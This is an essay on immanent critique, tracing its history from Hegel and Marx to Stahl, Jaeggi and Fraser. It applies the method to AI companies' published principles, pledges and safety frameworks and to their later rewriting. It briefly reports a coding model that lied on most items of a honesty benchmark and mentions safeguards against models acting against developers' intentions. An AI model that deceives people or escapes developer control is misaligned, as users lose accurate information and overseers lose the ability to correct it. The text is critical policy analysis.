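# Immanent critique of AI companies' ethics principles

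## What immanent critique is and how it differs from a charge of hypocrisy

Immanent critique is a form of social criticism in which the critic uses norms contained in people's own practice to judge both what they do and how they understand it, with the aim of changing both. The method goes back to the German philosophers G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) and Karl Marx (1818–1883). The Frankfurt School, a loose tradition of philosophers and social scientists that began in the 1930s at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, developed it further. Critics have lately applied it to companies that develop artificial intelligence, holding them to the ethics principles and safety commitments they publish. Few of these critics use the term "immanent critique", and much of what they do is simply to point out hypocrisy. The difference matters because a company can answer a charge of hypocrisy by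 lowering its stated standards.

### Three kinds of critique

In *What is Immanent Critique?* (2013), the philosopher Titus Stahl distinguishes immanent critique from two more familiar methods. One is external critique, in which the critic judges a practice by a standard justified independently of it, such as the commandments of the Bible or a philosopher's theory of justice. The critic then has to justify that standard to people who do not share it, which seems to require some access to objective moral truth. Even if the standard is correct, the people criticised may ask why it should concern them more than the standards they already live by.

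Internal critique avoids this difficulty by holding people to standards they already openly accept. Stahl's example is a group of foreign-policy makers who see themselves as defenders of human rights worldwide, while their country acts with no regard for human rights. The charge is easy to understand and needs no moral theory. But the internal critic asks only for consistency, which Stahl considers a weak demand because people can do evil consistently. Some practices are also better than their participants' account of them. And a mismatch between words and deeds doesn't settle which should change, since the policy makers could either start respecting human rights or stop talking about them.

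An immanent critic also starts from the practice, but looks for norms that go beyond both people's regular behaviour and their stated beliefs. The stated standard can therefore be criticised too. Rachel Fraser (2023), in *The Limits of Immanent Critique*, illustrates the difference with meritocracy. An internal critic observes that a society claims to reward talent but that birth matters more, and treats this as a failing the society could correct. An immanent critic argues that the failing follows from the ideal. If talent earns unequal rewards, the winners will pass advantages to their children, until inheritance counts for more than talent. This critic uncovers, in Fraser's words, "not hypocrisy, but a practical contradiction", meaning a conflict that the practice itself produces, so that it cannot fully meet its own norms without changing. Fraser offers the meritocracy argument only as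 an illustration, and doubts that the method works at all.

### From Hegel to Jaeggi

Hegel developed the method for forms of knowledge, meaning established ways of claiming and justifying that one knows something. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), he argued that each form already contains a standard for what counts as knowing, so the philosopher can test the form by its own standard without importing another. If the form falls short, it has to change, and its standard changes with it. The test then begins again. Hegel called this process "experience". As de Boer points out in *Hegel's Conception of Immanent Critique*, he never called it immanent critique; the name came later.

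Marx applied the idea to politics. In an 1843 letter to the radical writer Arnold Ruge, he argued that critics should develop new principles out of the world's existing ones, rather than confront the world with a ready-made doctrine and demand that it kneel. Critics who use this approach can still reach radical conclusions, since the principles they develop may differ from the norms they started with.

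Max Horkheimer, who directed the Frankfurt institute from 1930, gave the programme its name. In a 1937 essay he contrasted critical theory with "traditional" theory, in which social scientists take the existing order as given and describe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), Horkheimer wanted theorists to reflect on their own place in society and produce insights that could help change it. This required empirical research as well as philosophy.

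His colleague Theodor Adorno acknowledged that critics always bring concepts of their own. He argued that they must rework these concepts until they express what the thing under criticism, "left to itself, seeks to be", and then compare that with what it actually is. The standard he cared about most was autonomy. On Stahl's reading, Adorno thought that modern society leads people to expect a self-determined life but is structured so that they cannot have one.

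Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the school's second generation, looked for norms in communication. People who try to reach agreement by argument have to presuppose certain rules, such as that nobody may arbitrarily exclude a speaker or an objection. Even manipulators depend on such presuppositions, because they succeed only when listeners expect sincerity. Real discussions rarely live up to these rules, and a critic can assess how far they fall short.

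Scholars dispute whether this still counts as immanent critique. Habermas said it did not. Bourgeois consciousness had "become cynical", he wrote, and a critic could no longer appeal to its ideals and expect agreement. Stahl, in *Habermas and the Project of Immanent Critique*, replies that this argument applies only to critics who appeal to professed ideals. Habermas himself finds norms in what speakers do, and Stahl counts that as another type of immanent critique. Procyshyn, in *Titus Stahl, Immanent Critique*, a review of Stahl's later book, is unconvinced because Habermas's rules are supposed to hold for every possible speaker, whatever practices that speaker takes part in. The argument therefore looks closer to a transcendental one, about what makes communication possible at all. Habermas's remark about cynicism matters more here than the label. If companies publish principles merely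 for ethics-washing, which means using ethical language or institutions to deflect criticism or regulation without a matching change in conduct, they may ignore an appeal to those principles.

The Berlin philosopher Rahel Jaeggi has developed the method furthest in recent years. She describes forms of life as bundles of practices by which people try to solve problems. A crisis shows that a form of life is failing by its own measure, and people can learn from it. Susen (2022), in *Between forms of life and immanent criticism*, stresses that on Jaeggi's account the critic tests reality against the norm and also the norm against reality, so that both have to change. Susen has reservations about the idea of learning, since groups may disagree about whether a change is progress or a step back. Success is also hard to define. Supporters of a dictatorship could say that it solves its problems very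 well, and Jaeggi needs some way to reject that answer.

### The labour contract

The classic example comes from Marx's *Capital* (1867). A worker and an employer meet in the market as legal equals. The worker sells the use of his capacity to work for an agreed time, the employer pays the agreed wage, and either may refuse the deal. But the worker owns no land, workshop or machines, so he must work for somebody to live. Once hired, he works under the employer's orders, and the employer owns what he makes. The worker spends his wage on living and returns to the market with only his capacity to work to sell, while the employer returns with the profit.

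An external critic judges a practice by a standard from outside it. She may hold on religious grounds that nobody should work at another's command, or she may follow the American philosopher John Rawls and ask whether the inequality that employment produces benefits the worst off. Either objection may be right, but it gives an employer who rejects its premise no reason to change anything, and the worker may reject the premise too. To persuade them, the critic first has to win an argument about the foundations of morality.

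An internal critic holds employers to their own claim that labour contracts are free agreements between equals, so she looks for employers who withhold wages, lock the factory doors or obtain signatures by threats. These are serious wrongs that courts can often remedy. But once every employer honours every contract, she has nothing left to criticise, even though workers are still dependent.

The immanent critic starts from that point and assumes that everyone keeps the bargain. She treats freedom and equality as real norms that help make the whole arrangement possible, since a labour market needs people who are legally free to sell their work. But when people own very unequal amounts, the worker becomes dependent by exercising his freedom to contract. Susen reports that Jaeggi calls this the "inverted effectiveness" of norms, meaning that the norms operate but with contradictory results.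 Marx found the same pattern in disputes over the length of the working day. The employer claims a buyer's right to make full use of what he has paid for, while the worker claims a seller's right to keep his capacity to work from being ruined. Both rights follow equally from the rules of exchange, and Marx concluded that force decides between them.

She then has to explain the contradiction. Marx mocked "vulgar" critics who find contradictions everywhere and never show where they come from. Here the contradiction comes from the distribution of property, which the law of contract takes for granted. The criticism therefore applies to the shared understanding of freedom as well as to conduct, since defining freedom as only the absence of force at the moment of signing looks too narrow. A fuller idea of freedom, in which people have some say over the conditions of their work, develops from the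 old one.

A defender of wage labour can reasonably reply that a worker who can choose among many employers depends on none of them in particular, and that good public insurance makes refusal a real option. If so, the dependence comes from scarce jobs or weak protection, and reform can remove it without changing the contract. The critic has found a contradiction only if dependence follows from the normal working of the contract rather than from the circumstances around it, which is a question of fact. Even then, Stahl objects, Marx can show that a contradictory practice must give way somehow, but not what should replace it. Stronger labour law, worker representation on company boards and common ownership would all be candidates.

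### Three questions and a doubt

Stahl holds that any theory of immanent critique must answer three questions. Do practices contain norms that are neither what people regularly do nor what they believe? How can a critic know which norms a practice contains? And why should those norms bind anyone?

One group of theorists, among them the American political philosopher Michael Walzer, answers by interpretation. Their critic takes a community's professed ideals and draws out implications that its members have overlooked. Stahl sees two main difficulties. Few modern practices rest on a single set of ideals that everyone accepts, and where several readings are possible, the critic needs a further standard to show that hers is the binding one. He therefore prefers a practice-based answer, in which the critic looks at how people treat one another. (Alves (2025), in *Crítica imanente baseada em práticas*,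 defends the same approach and defines a social practice as a set of coordinated actions that is normative by its nature.)

To explain how such norms can exist, Stahl starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's puzzle about what it is to follow a rule, such as the rule for using the word "sweet". Past behaviour cannot settle which rule a speaker follows, because infinitely many rules fit any finite series of uses. The speaker's belief about the rule cannot settle it either, because the belief must be stated in words, which need rules of their own. Nor can a feeling of correctness, because then whatever seemed right would be right. But words do have meanings, so people must follow rules in some other way. Stahl, drawing on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, argues that they do so through mutual recognition. On this view, a norm exists in a community when each member recognises every other member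 as entitled to criticise or sanction him for departing from it, even if nobody can put the norm into words. Members also judge one another's criticism, so a person who rebukes others without cause can expect a rebuke in turn.

This suggests that a critic can identify the norms by observing who criticises whom and whose criticism others accept, then working out which norm makes the best sense of the pattern. The result may contradict what people say about themselves. Stahl mentions subordinate groups who describe their own way of life in a dominant group's disparaging terms but honour quite different principles, such as solidarity, in their dealings with each other.

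Stahl argues that immanent norms bind people because anyone committed to a standard has a reason to meet it, unless other reasons outweigh that one. He accepts that this holds even for bad norms. If a community professes equality between men and women, but its members tolerate or even applaud bad treatment of women, its immanent norm is one of discrimination. Stahl says the members do have a reason to endorse that norm openly, but a very weak one, which moral reasons easily defeat. So a critic who finds norms in a practice still needs some further judgement to tell which of them deserve support, and it is hard to see how that judgement could come from the practice alone.

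Fraser questions why a contradiction is a fault. An individual who adopts an aim and then undermines it is irrational, but she denies that the same holds for a society. She compares a panel of experts with a sample of the public. The panel's three members advise a government on whether emissions exceed a certain level, whether emissions above that level would bring dangerous warming, and whether dangerous warming will come. The first expert says yes to all three questions. The second accepts only the claim about the level of emissions, and the third only the claim about what such emissions would do. Each expert is consistent, but by majority vote the panel accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. This seems to be a fault in the panel, which has a common task. If a pollster found the same pattern of answers among members of the public, nobody would call the sample irrational. Fraser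 infers that demands for coherence apply only to agents, and she does not think that capitalist society is one.

A critic could answer that contradictions are bad for another reason, such as making a society unstable. But she then relies on the principle that societies should be stable, and Fraser asks where that principle gets its authority. If the authority comes from outside the practice, the critique is no longer immanent. Livia von Samson's "Is Immanent Critique Possible?" (2025) continues the debate in the *European Journal of Philosophy*. In *The Mechanics of Critique*, published in the same journal, O'Connor replies to Fraser that critics should not treat the fault in a contradictory society as if it were like an agent's irrationality, and that critique draws its force from the practical interests of the people in the situation.

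This doubt has less force against criticism of AI companies than against criticism of capitalism. Fraser herself groups corporations with human beings and clubs, in contrast to diffuse social orders. A company has directors, procedures and declared aims, so on her terms it can be called incoherent if it adopts an aim and then organises itself in a way that defeats it. The market in which these companies compete has no aims of its own, so a critic who locates the contradiction there has to answer Fraser's objection in full.

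### What AI companies publish

The most general documents set out principles, which are broad values that a company professes, such as fairness or benefit to humanity. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, declared in its 2018 charter that its primary duty was to humanity. Google's AI principles of the same year included being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. Such statements leave much to interpretation.

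Pledges to governments are mostly commitments, which are published statements that a company will or will not do something specific. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary pledges to the White House, including one to have internal and outside experts test their systems before release. Sixteen companies made further voluntary pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define thresholds at which the risks from a model would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

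The safety frameworks are the most detailed of these documents. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In each, the company names dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with building biological weapons, says how it will test for them, and makes further development or release conditional on safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. The companies write these frameworks themselves and can revise them.

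## Turning a published commitment into a test of conduct

Companies rarely publish a test of whether they have kept their principles, pledges and safety frameworks, so a critic who wants to judge a company's conduct by one of these documents has to build the test herself. She chooses the document and its dated version, separates its principles from its commitments, states what would count as keeping each one, gathers evidence, and gives the company a chance to respond. The order matters because a critic who starts with conduct that looks bad can usually find some document that can be read as condemning it.

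Small changes in wording can change who has promised what. The commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 covered only models more powerful overall than OpenAI's GPT-4 and every other model then released, so a company well behind the leaders could keep releasing models that the pledge did not cover. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

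The same document can also contain both principles and commitments. In the White House text, companies "commit generally" to protecting children, which is effectively a principle. Their promise to offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who report weaknesses in their systems is a commitment that outsiders can check. For each commitment, the critic writes down who must do what, for which models and by when, along with any exceptions and the evidence that would show whether the company kept it. She then looks for evidence on both sides and sends her findings to the company before publishing them, because it may have unreleased evidence or rely on an exception she overlooked. The company's answer may be wrong, but it often shows how the company interprets its promise.

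### Why principles resist testing

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that these principles were mostly too vague to guide action. "Fairness" and "dignity" are essentially contested concepts, meaning that people can sincerely and reasonably disagree about what they require. Suppose a company promises that its hiring software will be fair, and a larger share of male applicants than female applicants are qualified. If the software picks every qualified applicant and nobody else, some people would call it fair because it treats equally qualified people alike, and others would call it unfair because it selects men at a higher rate.

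Before engineers can follow a principle, somebody has to turn it into more specific norms and then into detailed requirements. Mittelstadt points out that each step involves a new choice that needs its own justification, so agreement on the principle does not carry over to the requirements. In medicine, ethics committees, licensing boards and professional societies have done this work over a long period. AI developers had no comparable institutions. Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) compared 22 sets of guidelines and found that they generally lacked any means of enforcement. Hagendorff also noticed that the values the guidelines mentioned most often, such as privacy and fairness, tended to be ones engineers could offer a technical fix for.

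If a critic accuses a company of unfairness, the company can reply with another reading of "fair", and the principle does not settle which reading is right. Stahl makes the same objection to critics who work by interpreting a community's ideals. Most tests therefore have to start from commitments rather than principles, though principles still have some use. Some conduct fails on every reasonable reading of a principle, and a principle can help a critic choose between two readings of a commitment.

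### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published by Wang, Huang and colleagues in August 2025, was the first comprehensive attempt at such a test. It covered all 16 companies that had signed by then, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded verbatim from the text, and scored every company one or zero on each, for 480 judgements. Two researchers scored each case separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

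Turning the commitments into indicators took a good deal of interpretation. For example, Wang and colleagues drew four indicators from one sentence of the seventh commitment, which concerns research on the risks that AI poses to society.

| Words in the commitment | What earned the point |
|---|---|
| "empowering trust and safety teams" | The company names such a team and gives it resources and authority to deal with risks |
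| "advancing AI safety research" | The company produces safety research, or tools for safeguards and safety tests |
| "advancing privacy" | The company reduces privacy risks from users' prompts or stored data |
| "protecting children" | The company works with specialist organisations against child sexual abuse material |

The commitments in the left-hand column are in the companies' own words, but Wang and colleagues wrote the tests in the right-hand column, and a different team could have set a different standard. They chose to credit constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because of its work with two specialist organisations, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also doubt whether commitments this broad mean much.

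The average company scored 53% in the full version of the paper and 54% in the shorter conference version. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The average depends on the weighting, because some commitments produced seven indicators and others only two. If each commitment counts equally, the average falls to 48%.

The lowest result, 17%, was for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. This commitment had three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. At one point per indicator, the 16 companies could have earned 48 points in total, and they earned 8. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, Amazon and Google one each, and the other 11 companies none.

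One of those zeros is doubtful. The full version's detailed table gives Palantir all three points by default because, to the researchers' knowledge, it does not develop frontier models, but the summary table gives it none. Counting those points would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero. The result would still be poor, but the discrepancy shows why a critic should record "does not apply" separately from "kept" and "not kept". The same problem affects the highest result, an average of 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them. Many companies received those points because their models produce neither. Among the seven companies whose models produce audio or images, the average was 84%.

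### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence by the end of 2024, which does not prove a breach. They used only material that the companies had released, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it would therefore score zero.

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, cites a study that found companies had "inconsistently fulfilled" earlier commitments, showing the most commitment to measures such as watermarking and the least to securing model weights. The pattern matches these scores, but it is easy to forget that the scores measure what companies disclosed. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, but the scores can't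 show whether its members kept their promises better or simply published more.

The scores need to be interpreted with the same caution. The evidence came from the companies, so a company could raise its score by describing its practices well, whether or not it followed them. The method is therefore weak at detecting ethics-washing, where the accuracy of the published account is in doubt.

Only the sixth commitment required companies to report publicly. By treating silence as failure on the other seven, Wang and colleagues added a norm of transparency that those commitments do not state. They acknowledge that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing evidence, and may have good reasons to keep security details private. They defend their choice on the grounds that the commitments were public and high-profile, and that the companies had themselves spoken in favour of transparency.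 They add that companies could probably reveal more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

The researchers do not present their study as immanent critique, and its standards come from more than one place. Their criticism of public reporting is internal, since the companies promised to publish and the researchers checked whether they had. Their appeal to the companies' general support for transparency is also internal, but weaker, because a company can favour transparency and, without contradicting itself, refuse to explain how it protects its most valuable files.

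An immanent argument would start from the practice of making public promises to a government. One stated aim of the White House commitments was to earn public trust, and a promise can hardly do that if outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept it. On Stahl's account, the critic would also have to show that the companies recognise outsiders as entitled to ask. There is some evidence that they do, since eight of them had published material about their conduct under the commitments, and six of the first seven signatories replied when *MIT Technology Review* asked in 2024 what they had done.

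That supports a norm that companies should give some account of themselves, but it does not establish that all the evidence must be public. On security matters, a confidential report to the government might be enough. A critic who holds that powerful companies owe proof to the public regardless is making an external criticism.

### Google and the Seoul commitments

In a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, much depended on the wording of a single promise. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests, although it said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". According to TIME, Google published a short model card, a document that describes a model and its tests, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document that detailed specific evaluations and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

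On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians, a number that has since grown to 63. Its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, accused the company of failing to honour the commitments it made at the Seoul summit. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that a Google spokesperson rejected the charge, saying that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers, among them the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

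TIME and Nolan both date the summit to February 2024, but the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from an archive of AI policy documents, dates from 21 May. Three of its paragraphs bear on the complaint:

- Paragraph I requires companies to assess a model's risks before "deploying" it. They should also consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".
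- Paragraph VII requires public transparency about how they carry out the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.
- Paragraph VIII, on which the letter mainly relies, requires them to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks.

The text sets no deadline for publishing any of this and does not define "deploying".

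Google did not clearly breach paragraph I. It said it had tested the model before release, and its critics have not shown otherwise. Google told TIME that it gave the model to the AI Security Institute only after the release, which makes its general statement about outside checks less reassuring. But the words "as appropriate" let companies judge when they need an outside evaluation.

Paragraph VIII is harder to assess. By late August Google had named the institute and three other testers in its answers to TIME. If a reply to a magazine five months after release counts as an explanation, Google kept this promise late, and the commitment sets no deadline. To charge Google with a breach, the critic therefore has to argue that the explanation was due when the public began to use the model. That is a reasonable premise, since people can't take account of safety information that arrives months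 after they start relying on a model.

Google's own defence in April was weaker. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said the model had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release. Doshi explained that Google made such releases in a limited way to collect feedback before the production launch, when it would publish a model card. But days earlier, the company had opened the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. This did not look like an experimental release as Google itself described one, so the criticism is internal and does not depend on a theory of what "deployment" means.

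The parliamentarians asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to disclose who outside the company tested each model and when. The first two requests would fill gaps in the Seoul text, which makes them useful but also suggests that the dispute was partly about wording, although the parliamentarians insisted that it was "not a matter of semantics or technicalities".

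The White House commitments might have given the critics a firmer basis. As Fortune (2025) noted in April, Google promised in 2023 to publish reports for all major public releases of models more powerful than the existing state of the art. The promise covers public releases, so the label "experimental" makes little difference, and Google's benchmark claims are evidence that the model was powerful enough to qualify. Critics relying on the commitments would still have had to argue about the delay.

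### Newer tests, and who settles the wording

Nobody appears to have repeated the White House exercise with evidence from 2026. Other assessments address different questions. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. This scoring is mainly external critique, since a company could follow its own framework fully and still score badly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) does compare words with conduct, and found that three companies' actions diverged from their reassuring public statements.

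The closest recent work tests individual promises. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026) describes cases collected by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The framework xAI published in August 2025 contained an unusually precise commitment not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. The company replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. A precise limit makes a breach much easier to see, but a company can still dispute which models the limit covers.

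OpenAI made a similar argument in February 2026. It classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. On Gallagher's reading of the company's Preparedness Framework, that classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the text was not ambiguous. No independent body was responsible for settling the disagreement before the release.

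*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors verify developers' safety claims using secure access to non-public information. This would help interpret the zeros in the White House study, because an auditor could check whether a company that says nothing publicly about protecting its model weights does protect them. It would help less with disputes like OpenAI's, unless the auditor also had authority to decide what the company's promise meant.

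## When a company weakens or withdraws its commitment

The arguments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok Code Fast 1 and GPT-5.3-Codex all concerned promises that were still in force. A company can also rewrite a promise. Doing so changes the standard an internal critic was using and closes the gap between the company's words and its conduct, even if the conduct stays the same. Google rewrote its AI principles in February 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The companies differed in how fully they explained the change and what they offered instead.

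### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's 2018 principles followed employee protests against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI for drone surveillance, as Donig recounts in *A Vanishing Act*. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, reports that Google did not renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems. Alongside seven principles, Google listed four kinds of application it would not "design or deploy". It called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", but also said it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned.

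On 4 February 2025 Google dropped the list. Its new text, Google's *AI Principles*, covers only part of the same ground.

| What Google ruled out in 2018 | What the new principles contain |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | A test of whether likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| Weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people | No equivalent |
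| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No equivalent |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Human oversight to align with international law and human rights |

The first row changed little because Google already weighed benefits against risks in 2018. In the last row, Google replaced a ban on a type of product with an aim for its own oversight.

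Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the company's reasons in the Google blog post *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and others had published common frameworks. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, which they believed democracies should win by working with companies that shared democratic values, including on national security.

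These are reasons to work more closely with democratic governments, perhaps on weapons too. They don't explain why Google gave up its promise about surveillance, since a democracy that respects human rights should not need surveillance that violates international norms. The post never mentions the dropped promises. When the news agency AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred to a blog post that did not mention them either, according to Fortune (2025).

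### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Once a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, it needed stricter safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't apply them at once, it would use interim measures. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the necessary security was in place.

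Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised that if it did lower the safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

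Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) moved this reasoning from the footnote to the introduction. Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that developers face a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on all of them. If one paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research, which could make the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

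In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added three practical reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- Governments had moved slowly and now gave priority to competitiveness and growth.
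- Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It will publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, though it says the goals are "not hard commitments". Every three to six months it will publish a risk report, which must discuss whether the company meets its own recommendations for the industry. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. If Anthropic decides to go ahead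 largely because rivals would impose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, must approve the report.

Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over all competitors in highly capable models, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the case people worry about most. The promise to delay while in the lead also ends once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant, which a long enough delay would cause.

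The revision is therefore smaller than it looks to someone who hasn't read the footnote, but it is still substantial. Under the old text, Anthropic had to point to a rival that had crossed a threshold, or was about to, before it could lower its safeguards. Anthropic has now dropped the unconditional commitment without waiting for such a rival. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has the same structure.

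In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI gave the change qualified support. They judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They valued the new reports but noted that these still rely largely on what the company says about itself. They also feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering as much in return.

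### The AI Safety Index

Reviewers for the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The panel called this "moving the goalposts". These four companies still received the highest grades of the nine that the seven outside reviewers assessed on 37 indicators in six categories. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

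The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. Its grades, like Wang and colleagues' scores, depend heavily on what companies disclose, and four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. None of this casts much doubt on the finding about pause commitments, since in Anthropic's case anyone can compare the old and new texts.

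Most of the grading is external critique. In the category of existential safety, for example, the reviewers ask whether a company's measures would keep a sufficiently capable system under human control. No company scored above D+, and one that had promised nothing could fail as badly as one that had broken its promises. Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. It also argued that open scrutiny is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. Mistral is disputing the standard, so the reviewers can't answer it by citing its own promises.

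The finding about pause commitments is different because it compares companies with their own earlier statements. A company can fall below its own former standard and still do better than its competitors. Anthropic, for example, received a B− for its safety framework, the best grade in that category, in the same edition that criticised it for weakening that framework.

### Three replies to a rewritten promise

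A critic can reply that other people relied on the old promise, that the change conflicts with a deeper norm the company still claims to hold, or that the conduct is wrong by an external standard. This division is provisional, and neither Stahl nor the companies' critics propose it.

The reply from reliance depends on the difference between a promise and a resolution. A person can give up a resolution to go running every morning without wronging anybody, but can't release himself from a promise to give a friend a lift. Google's pledge was close to a promise because it answered a protest, and some employees may have stayed or joined because of it. Donig notes that a good number of advanced AI researchers choose employers partly for their ethical commitments. Employees who relied on the pledge knew that Google might adapt its approach, so they had no guarantee that the pledge would last. But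 they could expect Google to say openly that it was dropping the pledge and to explain what it had learned that justified doing so. Google did neither, so the objection to how it made the change is stronger than the objection to the change itself.

Anthropic, by contrast, announced the revision, explained its reasons at length and acted before its models reached the higher safety levels. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and competition is the most predictable reason that it would. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, summarised the old policy as a promise that Anthropic would stop building systems if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them. People who understood it that way lost the protection they thought they had, although those who had read the footnote had less reason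 to count on it.

A critic can appeal to a deeper norm that Google still professes, respect for international law and human rights. This gives her little to use against weapons in general, because international law permits many of them and Google now says that AI should support the national security of democracies. She would have to show that a particular weapon or use was unlawful. But a surveillance system that violates internationally accepted norms will usually conflict with human rights as well, so the principle still counts against much of the surveillance that Google ruled out in 2018.

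Anthropic makes this reply easier by publishing the norm, so a critic doesn't have to infer it. Its recommendations for the industry describe what it believes would keep catastrophic risks reliably low, and its risk reports must discuss where Anthropic falls short of them. Anthropic accepts the norm but denies that following it unilaterally would reduce these risks, so the critic still has to show that a pause by one company would reduce them.

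She may have a stronger case if she cites a promise that Anthropic cannot rewrite alone. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic noted that the policy helped satisfy the commitments it had made in Seoul. The Seoul promise to keep risks below set thresholds does not depend on what competitors do, so it is hard to reconcile with a policy under which Anthropic may proceed because competitors are proceeding. However, the companies set the Seoul thresholds themselves, and Anthropic would break the promise only by going ahead with a model whose risks exceeded them.

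An external critic doesn't need any of these texts. She can hold that no private company should build weapons, or that no company may expose the public to a risk of catastrophe without the public's consent. Google and Anthropic cannot escape either objection by changing their published commitments. But she has to persuade people who think that democracies need such weapons, or that having a careful company at the frontier of AI development makes everyone safer. Anthropic's own statements give the second objection some support. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks, but the company also says that third parties should ideally judge such arguments for all frontier developers.

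### A safety company in the race

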